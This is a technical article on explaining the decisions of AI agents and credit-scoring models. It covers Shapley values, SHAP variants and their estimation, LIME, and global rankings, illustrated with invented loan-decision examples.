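# Explaining the decisions of AI agents with SHAP attributions, attention maps and global surrogate models

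## What it means to explain an agent's decision

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops ways to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. This was fairly easy with early systems. MYCIN, a program built at Stanford in the 1970s to diagnose blood infections, used hand-written rules and could answer a doctor's question by listing the rules it had used. Most current systems have no such rules. Training adjusts thousands or billions of numbers until the model fits past data, and even the developers generally can't tell from those numbers why one person got a loan and another didn't.

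Three well-known methods are meant to explain an agent's decision after it has been made. SHAP scores how much each input contributed to one output. An attention map shows which parts of a text a language model drew on while processing it. A global surrogate model is a small, readable model, such as a decision tree, that imitates a larger one.

None of the three methods began as a way of explaining agents. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, builds on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention in 2014 so that a translation network could draw on different words of the source sentence for each word of the translation. In 2017 the transformer, the design behind today's language models,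 made attention its central operation. Surrogates go back to the 1990s, when Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, among others, trained decision trees to copy the outputs of neural networks.

### From scoring models to tool-using agents

*TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition of an AI agent as a computational entity that perceives its environment and takes actions to achieve goals. This definition is broad and arguably includes thermostats. For questions about explanation, it is more useful to define an agent narrowly, as a software system that makes decisions or takes actions, such as declining a loan or calling a tool, with little or no human input at each step.

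That definition doesn't require a language model. A model that scores loan applications is part of an agent if the software around it acts on the score without waiting for a person. Upstart (2026), an American lending marketplace, reported that 91 percent of the loans made through it in the second quarter of 2026, excluding its revolving credit line, needed no human involvement on its side. This figure covers only loans that were made, so it leaves out the applicants whom the software turned down, who are presumably the most likely to want an explanation.

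Language-model agents are at the other end of the range. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes such an agent as a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data) coupled with a loop in which it can observe an environment, plan, call tools (software such as a database or another model), update a memory and check results. The Canadian bank TD (2026) launched one for mortgages and home-equity credit lines. It sorts a client's documents, extracts the key information, calculates income, compares the figures with parts of the bank's policy, looks for discrepancies and writes a summary memo for a human underwriter. According to the bank's early results, the time this work takes fell from an average of 15 hours to under three minutes. Nobody monitors the steps before the underwriter receives the memo, so an error in the income calculation would reach the underwriter as a finished number.

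Scoring models and agents differ in what there is to explain. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) formalise the difference in *From Features to Actions*. A scoring model is a fixed mapping, y = f(x), and an explanation relates one output y to one input x. An agent that works in steps produces a trajectory, τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T), where each s is the agent's internal state, a the action it took and o what it observed in return. People want to know why the agent chose one tool over another, or why it carried a wrong figure forward, and no single output contains the answer. Language models also usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same input can lead to different actions on a second run. Raza and colleagues count this among the obstacles to tracing and auditing what an agent did.

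### Features, tokens, outputs and thresholds

Scoring models mostly work on tabular data, laid out like a spreadsheet with one row per case and one column for each property, or feature. For example, the research prototype in *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) uses a table of 1,345,310 loans from the American lender Lending Club, with 18 features for each loan, including annual income, interest rate, home ownership and the ratio of debt to income. The model's output is an estimated probability that the borrower will default. About 20 percent of the borrowers in the table defaulted.

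An explanation has to specify which output it accounts for, because a system can produce more than one probability for the same person. For one applicant in Tiwari's test data, the model's raw probability was 0.9004. A further step called calibration, which adjusts probabilities to match how often borrowers really default, changed it to 0.6108. Both numbers come from the same features, but contributions that add up to the raw probability won't add up to the calibrated one.

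To turn either number into a decision, the system needs a decision threshold, a cut-off that converts a score into a category. CredWise sets it at 0.23, and anyone at or above that value counts as a predicted default. On the 56,311 loans of the test year, this rule flagged 22,091 borrowers, of whom 5,749 defaulted and 16,342 paid in full. A higher threshold would have avoided flagging many of those who paid but missed more of those who defaulted. A borrower with a score of 0.30 is therefore flagged partly because of their features and partly because someone set the threshold at 0.23, and a method that explains only the score leaves out the second reason.

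A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An apparent decision, such as "decline" or a call to a credit database, is therefore a short series of tokens that the model produced one at a time. A language model also has far more inputs. CredWise has 18 features with names that a loan officer knows, while a loan file of a few dozen pages contains many thousands of tokens. Chaduvula and colleagues note that scores spread over thousands of tokens are often hard to interpret.

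### Three distinctions

An explanation can be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the system's behaviour over many inputs. The same method can provide both. Tiwari uses SHAP locally to list what raised and lowered one applicant's risk, then averages the size of the SHAP scores over the whole test year to rank the features globally. Interest rate came first, followed by the length of the loan and home ownership. This ranking hardly changed between 2017 and 2018 (a rank correlation of 0.996, where 1 means an identical order). It is useful for understanding the model but explains very little about any one borrower. Someone with a low interest rate and heavy debts may have a high predicted risk because of features that rank low globally.

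**Post-hoc explanation and models readable by design.** Some models need no separate explanation as long as they stay small. Examples are a decision tree with five questions and a credit-scoring system that adds 20 points for a steady job and subtracts 30 for a missed payment. Anyone can follow the calculation from the input to the result. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output, produced afterwards without changing the model. SHAP scores, attention maps and surrogates are all post-hoc. A surrogate is itself a readable tree or rule list, but it describes another system, which still makes the decisions. A readable model may make wrong predictions about borrowers, but its printed rules are the rules it applies. A post-hoc explanation adds the risk that the account of the model is wrong.

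An explanation is **faithful** to the degree that it matches what drives the model's output, and **plausible** to the degree that people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. Much of the evidence on explanation methods is about plausibility, while the discussion around it is about faithfulness.

*Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) reports an experiment in which five language models classified financial statements as "fund" or "reject". Three methods, including SHAP, each produced heatmaps colouring the words it identified as important to the decision. Three human experts then judged the decisions and heatmaps for 70 samples over three rounds. Agreement among the experts, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was highest for SHAP. This result is useful for choosing a display that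 professionals read in the same way. It can't show that the coloured words drove the decision, because the experts may well agree on a heatmap that highlights what *they* would have looked at. Testing whether a heatmap is faithful to the model requires an intervention, such as removing the highlighted words and checking whether the decision changes.

Language models widen the gap because they can write fluent reasons for anything. Chaduvula and colleagues warn that a model's written step-by-step reasoning may be persuasive but misleading about what caused its answer. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) checks for this by comparing SHAP values for language models' credit risk estimates with the reasons the models gave for the direction of each feature's effect. It treats a mismatch as a warning sign. That seems reasonable, but SHAP values are themselves estimates under a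 particular definition of contribution, so a mismatch alone doesn't show which account is wrong. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) concludes that lenders should use a language model to put an auditable attribution ranking into words, but not to replace the method that produces the ranking.

### Who is asking

Whether an explanation is any good also depends on the person who wants it. There are four main audiences.

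The developer, who builds and repairs the system, asks "what failed, where, and why", as Chaduvula and colleagues put it. Above all, the answer must be faithful, because a convincing but wrong one leads the developer to fix a part that works.

The operator runs the system day to day or works beside it, like the underwriter at TD, and asks whether to rely on a particular output. Tiwari writes that a reviewer of a credit score may want to know why the applicant got a high score, which features affected it, and whether the result fits the lending policy. The last question differs from the others because the model contains no information about the policy. CredWise answers it with a separate component that looks up the relevant policy sections.

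A regulator cares less about any one applicant than about whether the system as a whole follows the rules and whether the lender can prove it. The regulator therefore needs global explanations and records that someone outside the company can check.

The person affected by a decision asks "why me?" and usually also "what would have to change?". American credit law requires lenders to give reasons for certain decisions. A plausible but unfaithful answer does the most harm to this audience. An applicant who is told that card debt was the problem may spend a year paying it off, apply again, and be refused for the same undisclosed reason as the first time.

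### A constructed example: one declined loan

The following case and all its numbers are invented. The agent in it makes the final decision itself, unlike CredWise and TD's agent, which leave that decision to a person.

1. A lender's website passes a loan application to a language-model agent. The file contains a form, three months of bank statements and a letter from the applicant's employer.
2. The agent reads the file and fills in three features: debt payments take up 45 percent of the applicant's income, she has missed two payments in the past two years, and she has been in her job for eight months.
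3. The agent calls a tool, a tabular risk model, and hands it the three features. The model returns a risk score of 0.70, its estimate of the probability of default. The average score over the lender's past applicants is 0.20.
4. The agent's instructions set a decision threshold of 0.50. The agent declines the loan and writes the applicant a letter.

SHAP explains the risk model's score. It assigns each of the three features a number, and the numbers add up to the difference between this applicant's score and the average, 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. These numbers would be the same if the agent had ignored the score and approved the loan.

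An attention map shows how much weight the language model gave each earlier token of the file as it processed a later one, for example when writing the figure 45 or the word "decline". Producing the map requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a lender that rents its language model over the internet often doesn't have. The map covers how the language model read the file and doesn't show how the risk model produced 0.70.

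The surrogate is fitted to the whole pipeline. An analyst collects several thousand past applications and the agent's decisions, then trains a small decision tree to predict the decision from the application. The tree might learn the rule "decline if debt payments exceed 40 percent of income and there is at least one missed payment". The reading, scoring and threshold steps affect this rule only through the decisions they produce, so two pipelines that reach the same decisions in different ways would get the same tree.

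Now suppose that the agent misread the bank statements. It counted a loan that the applicant had already repaid, and her true debt burden is 25 percent of income. SHAP may well assign most of the 0.50 to debt, which would be faithful to the risk model, since the model did receive the figure 45. An attention map might show that the agent drew on the line about the old loan, if someone thought to check that step. The surrogate, using the correct figure, would predict an approval, so the applicant would be among the cases where the tree and the agent disagree. The most direct evidence of the mistake is the record of what the agent passed to the risk model, compared with the bank statement. Roth, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Systems*, argue for similar reasons that systems which use tools need system-level explanations, covering which tools the agent used, how it used them,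 and how the results influenced what it did next.

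## How Shapley values divide one decision among its inputs

The declined applicant scored 0.50 above the average, and SHAP splits that 0.50 among the risk model's inputs. Removing one input at a time and measuring how far the score falls can miss their contributions when inputs overlap. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) illustrates this with "1 OR 1", a logical expression that equals 1 if at least one of its two values is 1. Hiding either value still leaves the result certain to be 1, so both get a contribution of zero and nothing accounts for the result. In the same way, a recent bankruptcy and a run of missed payments could both get zero if either alone would have been enough to give an applicant a high score.

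Shapley values divide a decision among its inputs by comparing the results for every combination of hidden and visible inputs. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least one of its two inputs is 1, and in this case both are. With both inputs hidden, and 0 and 1 equally likely for each, the output is 1 with probability 3/4. Revealing one input raises this probability to 1, and revealing the other then adds nothing. Each input therefore adds 1/4 if it is revealed first and 0 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1/8. The two Shapley values add up to 1/4, the total rise in probability from 3/4 to 1.

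Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved that this average is the Shapley value, the rule from 1953 that SHAP builds on. It applies to games in which each group of players, or coalition, earns a certain amount. For a model, the players are the inputs, and a coalition's earnings are the model's expected output when only the inputs in that coalition are present.

### The formula and a worked loan

The Shapley value of input i is

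φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all n inputs, and S is a coalition that doesn't contain input i. The sum runs over all such coalitions, including the empty one. The value function v gives the model's expected output for a coalition, so the second bracket is the change in expected output when i joins S.

The first bracket is a weight. If the inputs arrive one at a time, with all n! orders equally likely, the weight is the probability that the inputs in S, and no others, arrive before i. There are |S|! ways to order the inputs that come before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to order those that come after. φᵢ is therefore the average change that i makes when it arrives, over all the orders.

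Suppose the lender uses a risk model with three inputs: income (I), missed payments (M) and loan size (L). An applicant with a low income, two missed payments and a large loan gets a score of 0.70, and the average is 0.20 as before. These are the values of the eight coalitions, again invented:

| Inputs present | Expected score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.20 |
| I | 0.25 |
| M | 0.40 |
| L | 0.25 |
| I and M | 0.50 |
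| I and L | 0.35 |
| M and L | 0.50 |
| I, M and L | 0.70 |

If the inputs arrive in the order I, M, L, the expected score goes from 0.20 to 0.25, then to 0.50, then to 0.70. Income adds 0.05, missed payments 0.25 and loan size 0.20. Other orders give other amounts:

| Order of arrival | I adds | M adds | L adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, M, L | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| I, L, M | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
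| M, I, L | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| M, L, I | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| L, I, M | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| L, M, I | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| **Average** | **0.117** | **0.267** | **0.117** |

Apart from rounding, the averages add up to 0.50. The formula gives the same numbers with fewer terms, because it groups the orders in which the same inputs come before i. For missed payments, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two:

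φ_M = ⅓(0.40 − 0.20) + ⅙(0.50 − 0.25) + ⅙(0.50 − 0.25) + ⅓(0.70 − 0.35) = 0.267

According to the table of coalitions, the expected score without the missed payments is 0.35. Subtracting their attribution of 0.267 from 0.70 gives 0.433 instead, because part of the score comes from combinations of inputs, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko call interactions. On their own, income and loan size add 0.05 each and missed payments add 0.20. Each of the three pairs adds 0.05 beyond what its members add separately, and all three inputs together add a final 0.05. The Shapley value divides every interaction equally among the inputs involved. Income gets its own 0.05, half of two pairs' interactions (0.025 each) and a third of the last one (0.017), for a total of 0.117. More than half of income's attribution is thus a share of joint effects, which a reader couldn't tell from the total alone.

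Three inputs form eight coalitions, but the 18 features in CredWise form 262,144, so software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of coalitions, and the results contain some sampling error.

### The axioms and what they guarantee

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms.

1. **Efficiency.** The attributions add up to v(N) − v(∅), the gap between the applicant's score and the average. The lender has to account for the whole 0.50.
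2. **Symmetry.** If two inputs make the same difference to every coalition that contains neither of them, they get equal attributions. Income and loan size are interchangeable in this way, so both get 0.117.
3. **Null player.** An input that never changes the value of any coalition gets zero. An application's serial number should get nothing if it has no effect on the expected score.
4. **Additivity.** If v and w are two value functions, φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w). If the lender adds a default score and a fraud score, income's attribution for the total is the sum of its attributions for the two scores.

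Shapley's own list has only three axioms because one of them covers both efficiency and the null player (*Shapley value*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics).

Interactions make it fairly easy to see why no other rule works. Any value function is the sum of its interactions plus the starting value v(∅), and each interaction can be treated as its own game. In the game for the 0.05 interaction between income and missed payments, loan size is a null player and gets nothing. Income and missed payments are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, which must add up to 0.05 by efficiency. By additivity, each input's total is the sum of its shares from all these games, so no other division is possible.

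This argument applies the axioms to many games, but a lender explaining one decision has only one. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that it is enough to apply them to that game and to the games formed by adding and subtracting its subgames, which are the same game with some players left out.

Additivity is the axiom least obviously connected to fairness, but it is convenient. Many credit models add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, and additivity lets software explain each tree separately and then add the results.

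Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, connected the Shapley value to other explanation methods that were already popular. They defined a class of methods that describe a model's output for one case as

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

where each zᵢ is 1 if input i is present and 0 if it is absent. Six existing methods fit this form, including LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour around one case. Lundberg and Lee's theorem is that only Shapley values have this form and three further properties. Local accuracy corresponds to efficiency. Missingness gives zero to an input that is absent from the case. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input's contribution stays the same or grows in every coalition, its attribution doesn't fall.

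Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that symmetry doesn't follow from Lundberg and Lee's three properties, although Lundberg and Lee call it redundant. A rule that always uses the same order of arrival is a counterexample. In the loan example, using only the order I, M, L would satisfy all three properties and still give loan size 0.20 and income 0.05. Adding symmetry as a fourth property fixes this.

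A more serious limitation, explained in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), is that the theorem establishes a unique answer for a fixed value function v but doesn't determine which v to use. Two analysts who choose different value functions can follow all the axioms and still give the same applicant different attributions.

### What "absent" means

The value function is hard to choose because a risk model can't run with income left blank. Calculating v(M) requires choosing what to give the model in place of the other two inputs. In earlier work, Štrumbelj and Kononenko trained a new model for each coalition, using only the inputs in it. This avoids blanks, but the explanation covers a family of models, only one of which scored the applicant. Most methods now keep the original model and fill in the missing values.

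**A fixed baseline** replaces each absent input with a value chosen in advance, such as the average income. This takes little compute because each coalition needs only one run of the model. The attributions explain the difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the baseline, so they can change a lot with the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi see this as useful flexibility. For a denied loan, they suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on things she can't change, such as her age, so that the explanation covers only what she can change. Age then gets an attribution of zero. This is fine for giving advice, but age would get a zero even if the model penalised her heavily for it, so the zero is not evidence that the model doesn't discriminate by age.

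**Marginal sampling** takes the absent values from background data. To calculate v(M), the software keeps the applicant's two missed payments, copies the income and loan size of a past applicant, and runs the model. It repeats this for other past applicants and averages the scores. If it used four past applicants and the model returned 0.25, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60, v(M) would be 0.40. In symbols, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where x_S stands for the applicant's own values and X_rest for the values from background data.

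The attributions also depend on the choice of background data. If the lender uses only approved applicants, and their average score is 0.10, the attributions have to add up to 0.60 instead of 0.50. They then explain why she scored worse than the people who got loans, which may be closer to what she wants to know.

**Conditional sampling** uses only background records that match the applicant on the inputs that are present: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. v(M) is then the average score of past applicants who also missed two payments. These people probably had lower incomes than average, so v(M) includes some of the effect of low income.

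An extreme case shows how much the choice between marginal and conditional sampling can matter. Suppose a model returns its first input, f(x) = x₁, and never uses x₂. In the data, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, as when a table lists both annual and monthly income. Both inputs have a mean of 0 and equal 1 for the applicant.

| Sampling | v(none) | v(x₁) | v(x₂) | v(both) | Attributions to x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
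| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Conditional | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Marginal and conditional sampling differ only in v(x₂). Marginal sampling sets x₂ to 1 and draws x₁ from everyone in the data, so the expected output stays at 0. Conditional sampling draws x₁ only from people whose x₂ is 1, and their x₁ is always 1, so the expected output rises to 1. Under conditional sampling, whichever input is added first therefore contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, which gives each an average contribution of 0.5. A fixed baseline of 0 gives the same result as marginal sampling.

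The name SHAP covers both definitions. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations, then assumed that features are independent and used marginal expectations instead, to make the calculation manageable. The two definitions agree when features are independent, but features in credit data usually aren't, since people with higher incomes tend to take out larger loans. Marginal values are also called interventional, and conditional ones observational. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) calls conditional sampling "on-manifold" because it stays within the combinations of feature values that occur in real data.

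Conditional values are also hard to estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a case where an applicant's income, loan size and other values are all so precise that nobody else in the data shares any of them, so the only matching record is her own. The first input added then gets the whole 0.50, and after averaging over all orders, each of three inputs gets 0.167 regardless of how the model works. Counting near matches avoids this problem, but the attributions then depend on how near a match has to be. Sundararajan and Najmi tried cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, got different attributions, and found no clear reason to prefer either.

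### True to the model or true to the data

The main objection to conditional sampling is that it gives credit to inputs that the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional sampling gave non-zero attributions to the other seven too. This doesn't strictly violate the null player axiom, because the axiom applies to v, and v changes when an unused feature provides information about the features in use. Sundararajan and Najmi accept this, but they argue that people naturally want the axioms to hold for the model itself. An auditor checking that a model ignores a forbidden feature might see a large attribution and wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

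Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make a causal argument for marginal sampling. They treat a program's inputs as the causes of its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. To measure the effect of one cause, an experimenter sets it to a value and leaves the others alone. If we observe that someone's monthly income is high, we can infer that their annual income is high too. But typing a high number into the monthly income field doesn't change the annual income field, so if the model only reads annual income, the score stays the same and marginal sampling gives monthly income no credit. In their view, marginal sampling, which Lundberg and Lee used as an approximation, is the right definition, and researchers who tried to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates were making it worse.

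I find this argument convincing for questions about the program.

Janzing and colleagues compared marginal and conditional sampling on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor data, and found smaller errors with marginal sampling. They took the true attribution to be the feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]). Marginal sampling produces exactly this value for a linear model, so the experiments show how far conditional values are from marginal ones but not which definition is right.

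The main objection to marginal sampling is that it runs the model on cases that can't exist, such as someone with a high annual income and a low monthly one. Such cases don't appear in the training data, so the model's output for them may be meaningless. *Causal Shapley Values* offers another option, filling in absent features with the values they would take if someone changed the present features in the real world.

 

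According to *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), causal Shapley values equal the marginal values if two features only share a common cause, and the conditional values if each feature influences the other. But the analyst has to know which case applies.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the question. Marginal values are "true to the model", while conditional values are "true to the data".

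Their example for marginal sampling is a bank that uses logistic regression, a simple and widely used scoring model, to predict defaults on Lending Club loans. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution and reset up to ten of them to the average, one at a time in rank order. The predicted log odds of default, the scale on which a logistic regression is linear, fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result is almost automatic, because on that scale a feature's marginal value is the change from resetting it to its average. It still illustrates a real problem, since an applicant given a conditional ranking might work on something that the model doesn't use. Even a marginal ranking is not a causal forecast, because resetting a number in a model is different from changing it in someone's life.

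Their example for conditional sampling is the search for genes that affect how a cancer responds to drugs. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use one feature from a group of similar ones and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values identified more of the 40 at every position in the ranking, because these values also gave credit to genes the lasso had ignored. Marginal values gave similar results when the lasso was replaced with an elastic net, which spreads weight across similar features. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. Changing the model may therefore be more practical than changing the value function, even when the question is about the data.

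Chen and colleagues also see a possible benefit in crediting unused features. They trained a model on data from 25,535 people to predict five-year mortality from four features. Body mass index wasn't one of them, but it got a sizeable conditional attribution because it correlates with waist circumference and other features. They suggest that the same effect could reveal when a model indirectly relies on a sensitive feature that its developers left out. This is compatible with Sundararajan and Najmi's warning, because a conditional attribution shows that the output is related to a feature, while only a marginal one addresses whether the model uses it. An auditor could therefore calculate both. A zero marginal value with a large conditional value suggests that other inputs are standing in for the excluded feature.

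Marginal sampling or a carefully chosen baseline is usually the better choice for a declined applicant or a developer looking for a bug, because both want to know what this model did with its inputs. Conditional sampling suits a researcher who wants to know which characteristics are associated with default and cares little about the particular model.

It is less clear that the choice of version matters to people who use the explanations at work. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values, including ones with fixed baselines and with marginal and conditional sampling. Its 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. None of the versions made participants more accurate than they were without an explanation, but explanations consistently made them more confident. This is a reason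 for caution about using SHAP to support decisions. However, participants judged whether a case was risky, not why the model had given it a certain score, so the experiment doesn't show which version explains a model best.

### From single decisions to global rankings

Attributions for individual decisions can also provide a picture of the whole model, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes. The usual method is the one that Tiwari used for CredWise, averaging the sizes of the attributions over many people:

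importance of feature j = (1/K) × (|φⱼ| for person 1 + … + |φⱼ| for person K)

Chen and colleagues ranked the genes in the same way. The formula omits the sign because positive and negative values would otherwise cancel. In a linear model with marginal sampling, for example, every feature's values average exactly zero over the background data.

The ranking no longer shows direction, so interest rate can come first without any indication of whether high rates raise or lower the predicted risk. Averaging can also give a low rank to features that strongly affect only a few people. Suppose a past bankruptcy adds 0.40 to the score of one applicant in a hundred and has almost no effect on the others. Its average effect is about 0.004, so it ranks below a feature that moves everyone's score by 0.01.

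Similar features can also lower each other's rank. If a model spreads its reliance on income over four nearly identical columns, each might average 0.03 while loan size averages 0.05. Loan size then ranks first, although the income columns together may matter more.

A summary plot avoids some of these problems. It has a row for each feature, with one dot per person in each row. The dot's position shows the attribution, and its colour shows the feature's value. The bankruptcy would appear as a few dots far to the right, and a consistent colour pattern would show the direction of the effect.

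Averages can also hide differences between groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes models that favour a group on one feature and disadvantage it on another, so that the two effects cancel and approval rates look equal. Ferrara proposes training a second model to predict a person's group from their Shapley values alone. If it does better than chance, the explanations differ between the groups even where the outcomes don't. Ferrara counts this as unequal treatment because his definition of equal treatment also rules out indirect dependence on group membership. The test would be less conclusive under a narrower definition, because if one group has lower incomes, its attributions for income will differ even when the model applies the same formula to everyone. An auditor would still need to find out which features reveal a person's group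 and whether the lender has a good reason to use them.

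## How SHAP values are computed and why repeated runs differ

Each extra input doubles the number of coalitions, from 8 for the three inputs in the loan example to 1,048,576 for 20. With 100 background records for each coalition, an exact calculation for one applicant with 20 inputs would take about 105 million runs of the model. Software uses shortcuts instead, and most of them involve random sampling, so a lender can explain the same decision twice and get two different lists of reasons.

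### Permutation sampling

The simplest shortcut is to average over a random sample of the orders in which inputs can be added. For each order, the software starts with a record from the background data, switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, and records the change in output at each step. One order takes n + 1 model runs, or 21 for 20 features. Each input's attribution is its average change across the sampled orders. Since the method only requires running the model, it also works when the players are an agent's tools instead of features.

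The error comes from the orders that the software didn't draw. Suppose it draws two of the six orders in the loan example: I, M, L and M, I, L. Loan size gets 0.20 and income 0.075, although both should get 0.117. The attributions still add up to 0.50, so checking the total doesn't reveal the error. Drawing more orders reduces the error, but halving it takes four times as many. For missed payments, the typical error is about 0.06 with one order and 0.006 with 100.

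Pairing each order with its reverse improves the estimates with little extra computation. Averaging the orders I, M, L and L, M, I gives income and loan size 0.125 each and missed payments 0.25, all within 0.02 of the exact values. For any two inputs, each comes after the other in one of the two orders, so their interaction is split equally between them, as it is in the exact SHAP values. Only interactions among three or more inputs still cause errors.

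### LIME's local linear fit

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a close relative of SHAP that doesn't start from game theory. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it as a way to explain any classifier. The software makes thousands of altered copies of the case, for example by deleting random words from a text, and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple model g to the results by minimising

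Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f(z) is the classifier's output for an altered copy z, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros marking which parts of the original the copy still has. D is the distance between the copy and the original x. π gives closer copies more weight, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. Ω penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used a linear model for g and capped the number of words it could use, so the output is a short list of words with their coefficients.

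"Why Should I Trust You?" applies LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. The explanation for one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion, a problem the accuracy figure did not reveal. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

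Using 5,000 altered copies of a case, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees and about ten minutes to explain an image classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the random choice of copies among the sources of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. More copies reduce this noise, but not the error from fitting a straight line to a model that curves sharply near the case. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the line fits the copies and showing users the result.

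LIME's coefficients also don't have to add up to the score. If σ is so large that all eight coalitions in the loan example count equally, the best linear fit gives missed payments 0.2625 and the other two inputs 0.1125 each. The total is 0.4875 instead of 0.50, and a different σ would give different numbers.

### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values. Their method, KernelSHAP, drops the complexity penalty and gives each coalition S of the n inputs the weight

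π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and the full coalition, which forces the attributions to add up to exactly the gap between the applicant's score and the average.

The loan example can be solved by hand because all six remaining coalitions have the same weight, 1/3. Adding income to the empty coalition raises the score by 0.05, and removing it from the full one lowers the score by 0.20, for an average of 0.125. Loan size has the same average, and missed payments average 0.20 and 0.35, which gives 0.275. The three averages add up to 0.525, which is 0.025 more than the required total of 0.5. The regression subtracts a third of this excess from each average, leaving 0.117, 0.117 and 0.267, which are the exact Shapley values rounded to three decimal places.

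With 20 inputs, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.05, while a coalition of ten has a weight of about 0.000001. A few very small and very large coalitions can therefore give the software a lot of information, and Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needs fewer model runs than permutation sampling for similar accuracy. The user sets the number of coalitions to evaluate, and each one takes one model run per background record. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) notes that the estimates converge to the exact values as this number approaches all 2ⁿ coalitions, but that in practice it is often orders of magnitude smaller.

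KernelSHAP has two sources of sampling error, the coalitions and the background records. Most recent work tries to reduce the first. LeverageSHAP changes the probability of drawing each coalition. *Verified SHAP* (2026) compared its estimates with exact values for neural networks and found smaller errors than KernelSHAP's. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interactions to the regression. It also proves that drawing each coalition together with its complement, the inputs left out of it, has the same effect as adding all the pairwise interactions. Pairing coalitions this way is the regression counterpart of pairing an order of the inputs with its reverse.

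*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that, for n inputs, evaluating a number of coalitions proportional to n log⁴ n is enough for KernelSHAP, and n log² n for LeverageSHAP. Both grow much more slowly than 2ⁿ, but the result doesn't specify the constants, so a lender can't use it to work out how many coalitions to evaluate.

### TreeSHAP

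*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which calculates exact SHAP values for models made of decision trees. It takes the trees as input instead of treating the model as a black box. To find the value of a coalition, the algorithm starts at the top of a tree. If the feature at a split is present, it follows the applicant's branch. If the feature is absent, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training records that went that way.

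Repeating this for every coalition would take time proportional to TL2ᴹ, where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and M the number of features. TreeSHAP goes through each tree once and keeps track of the share of coalitions of each size that reaches each leaf. This reduces the time to TLD², where D is the depth of the deepest tree. Explaining one prediction from a model with 100 features and 1,000 trees of depth 10 took 0.08 seconds.

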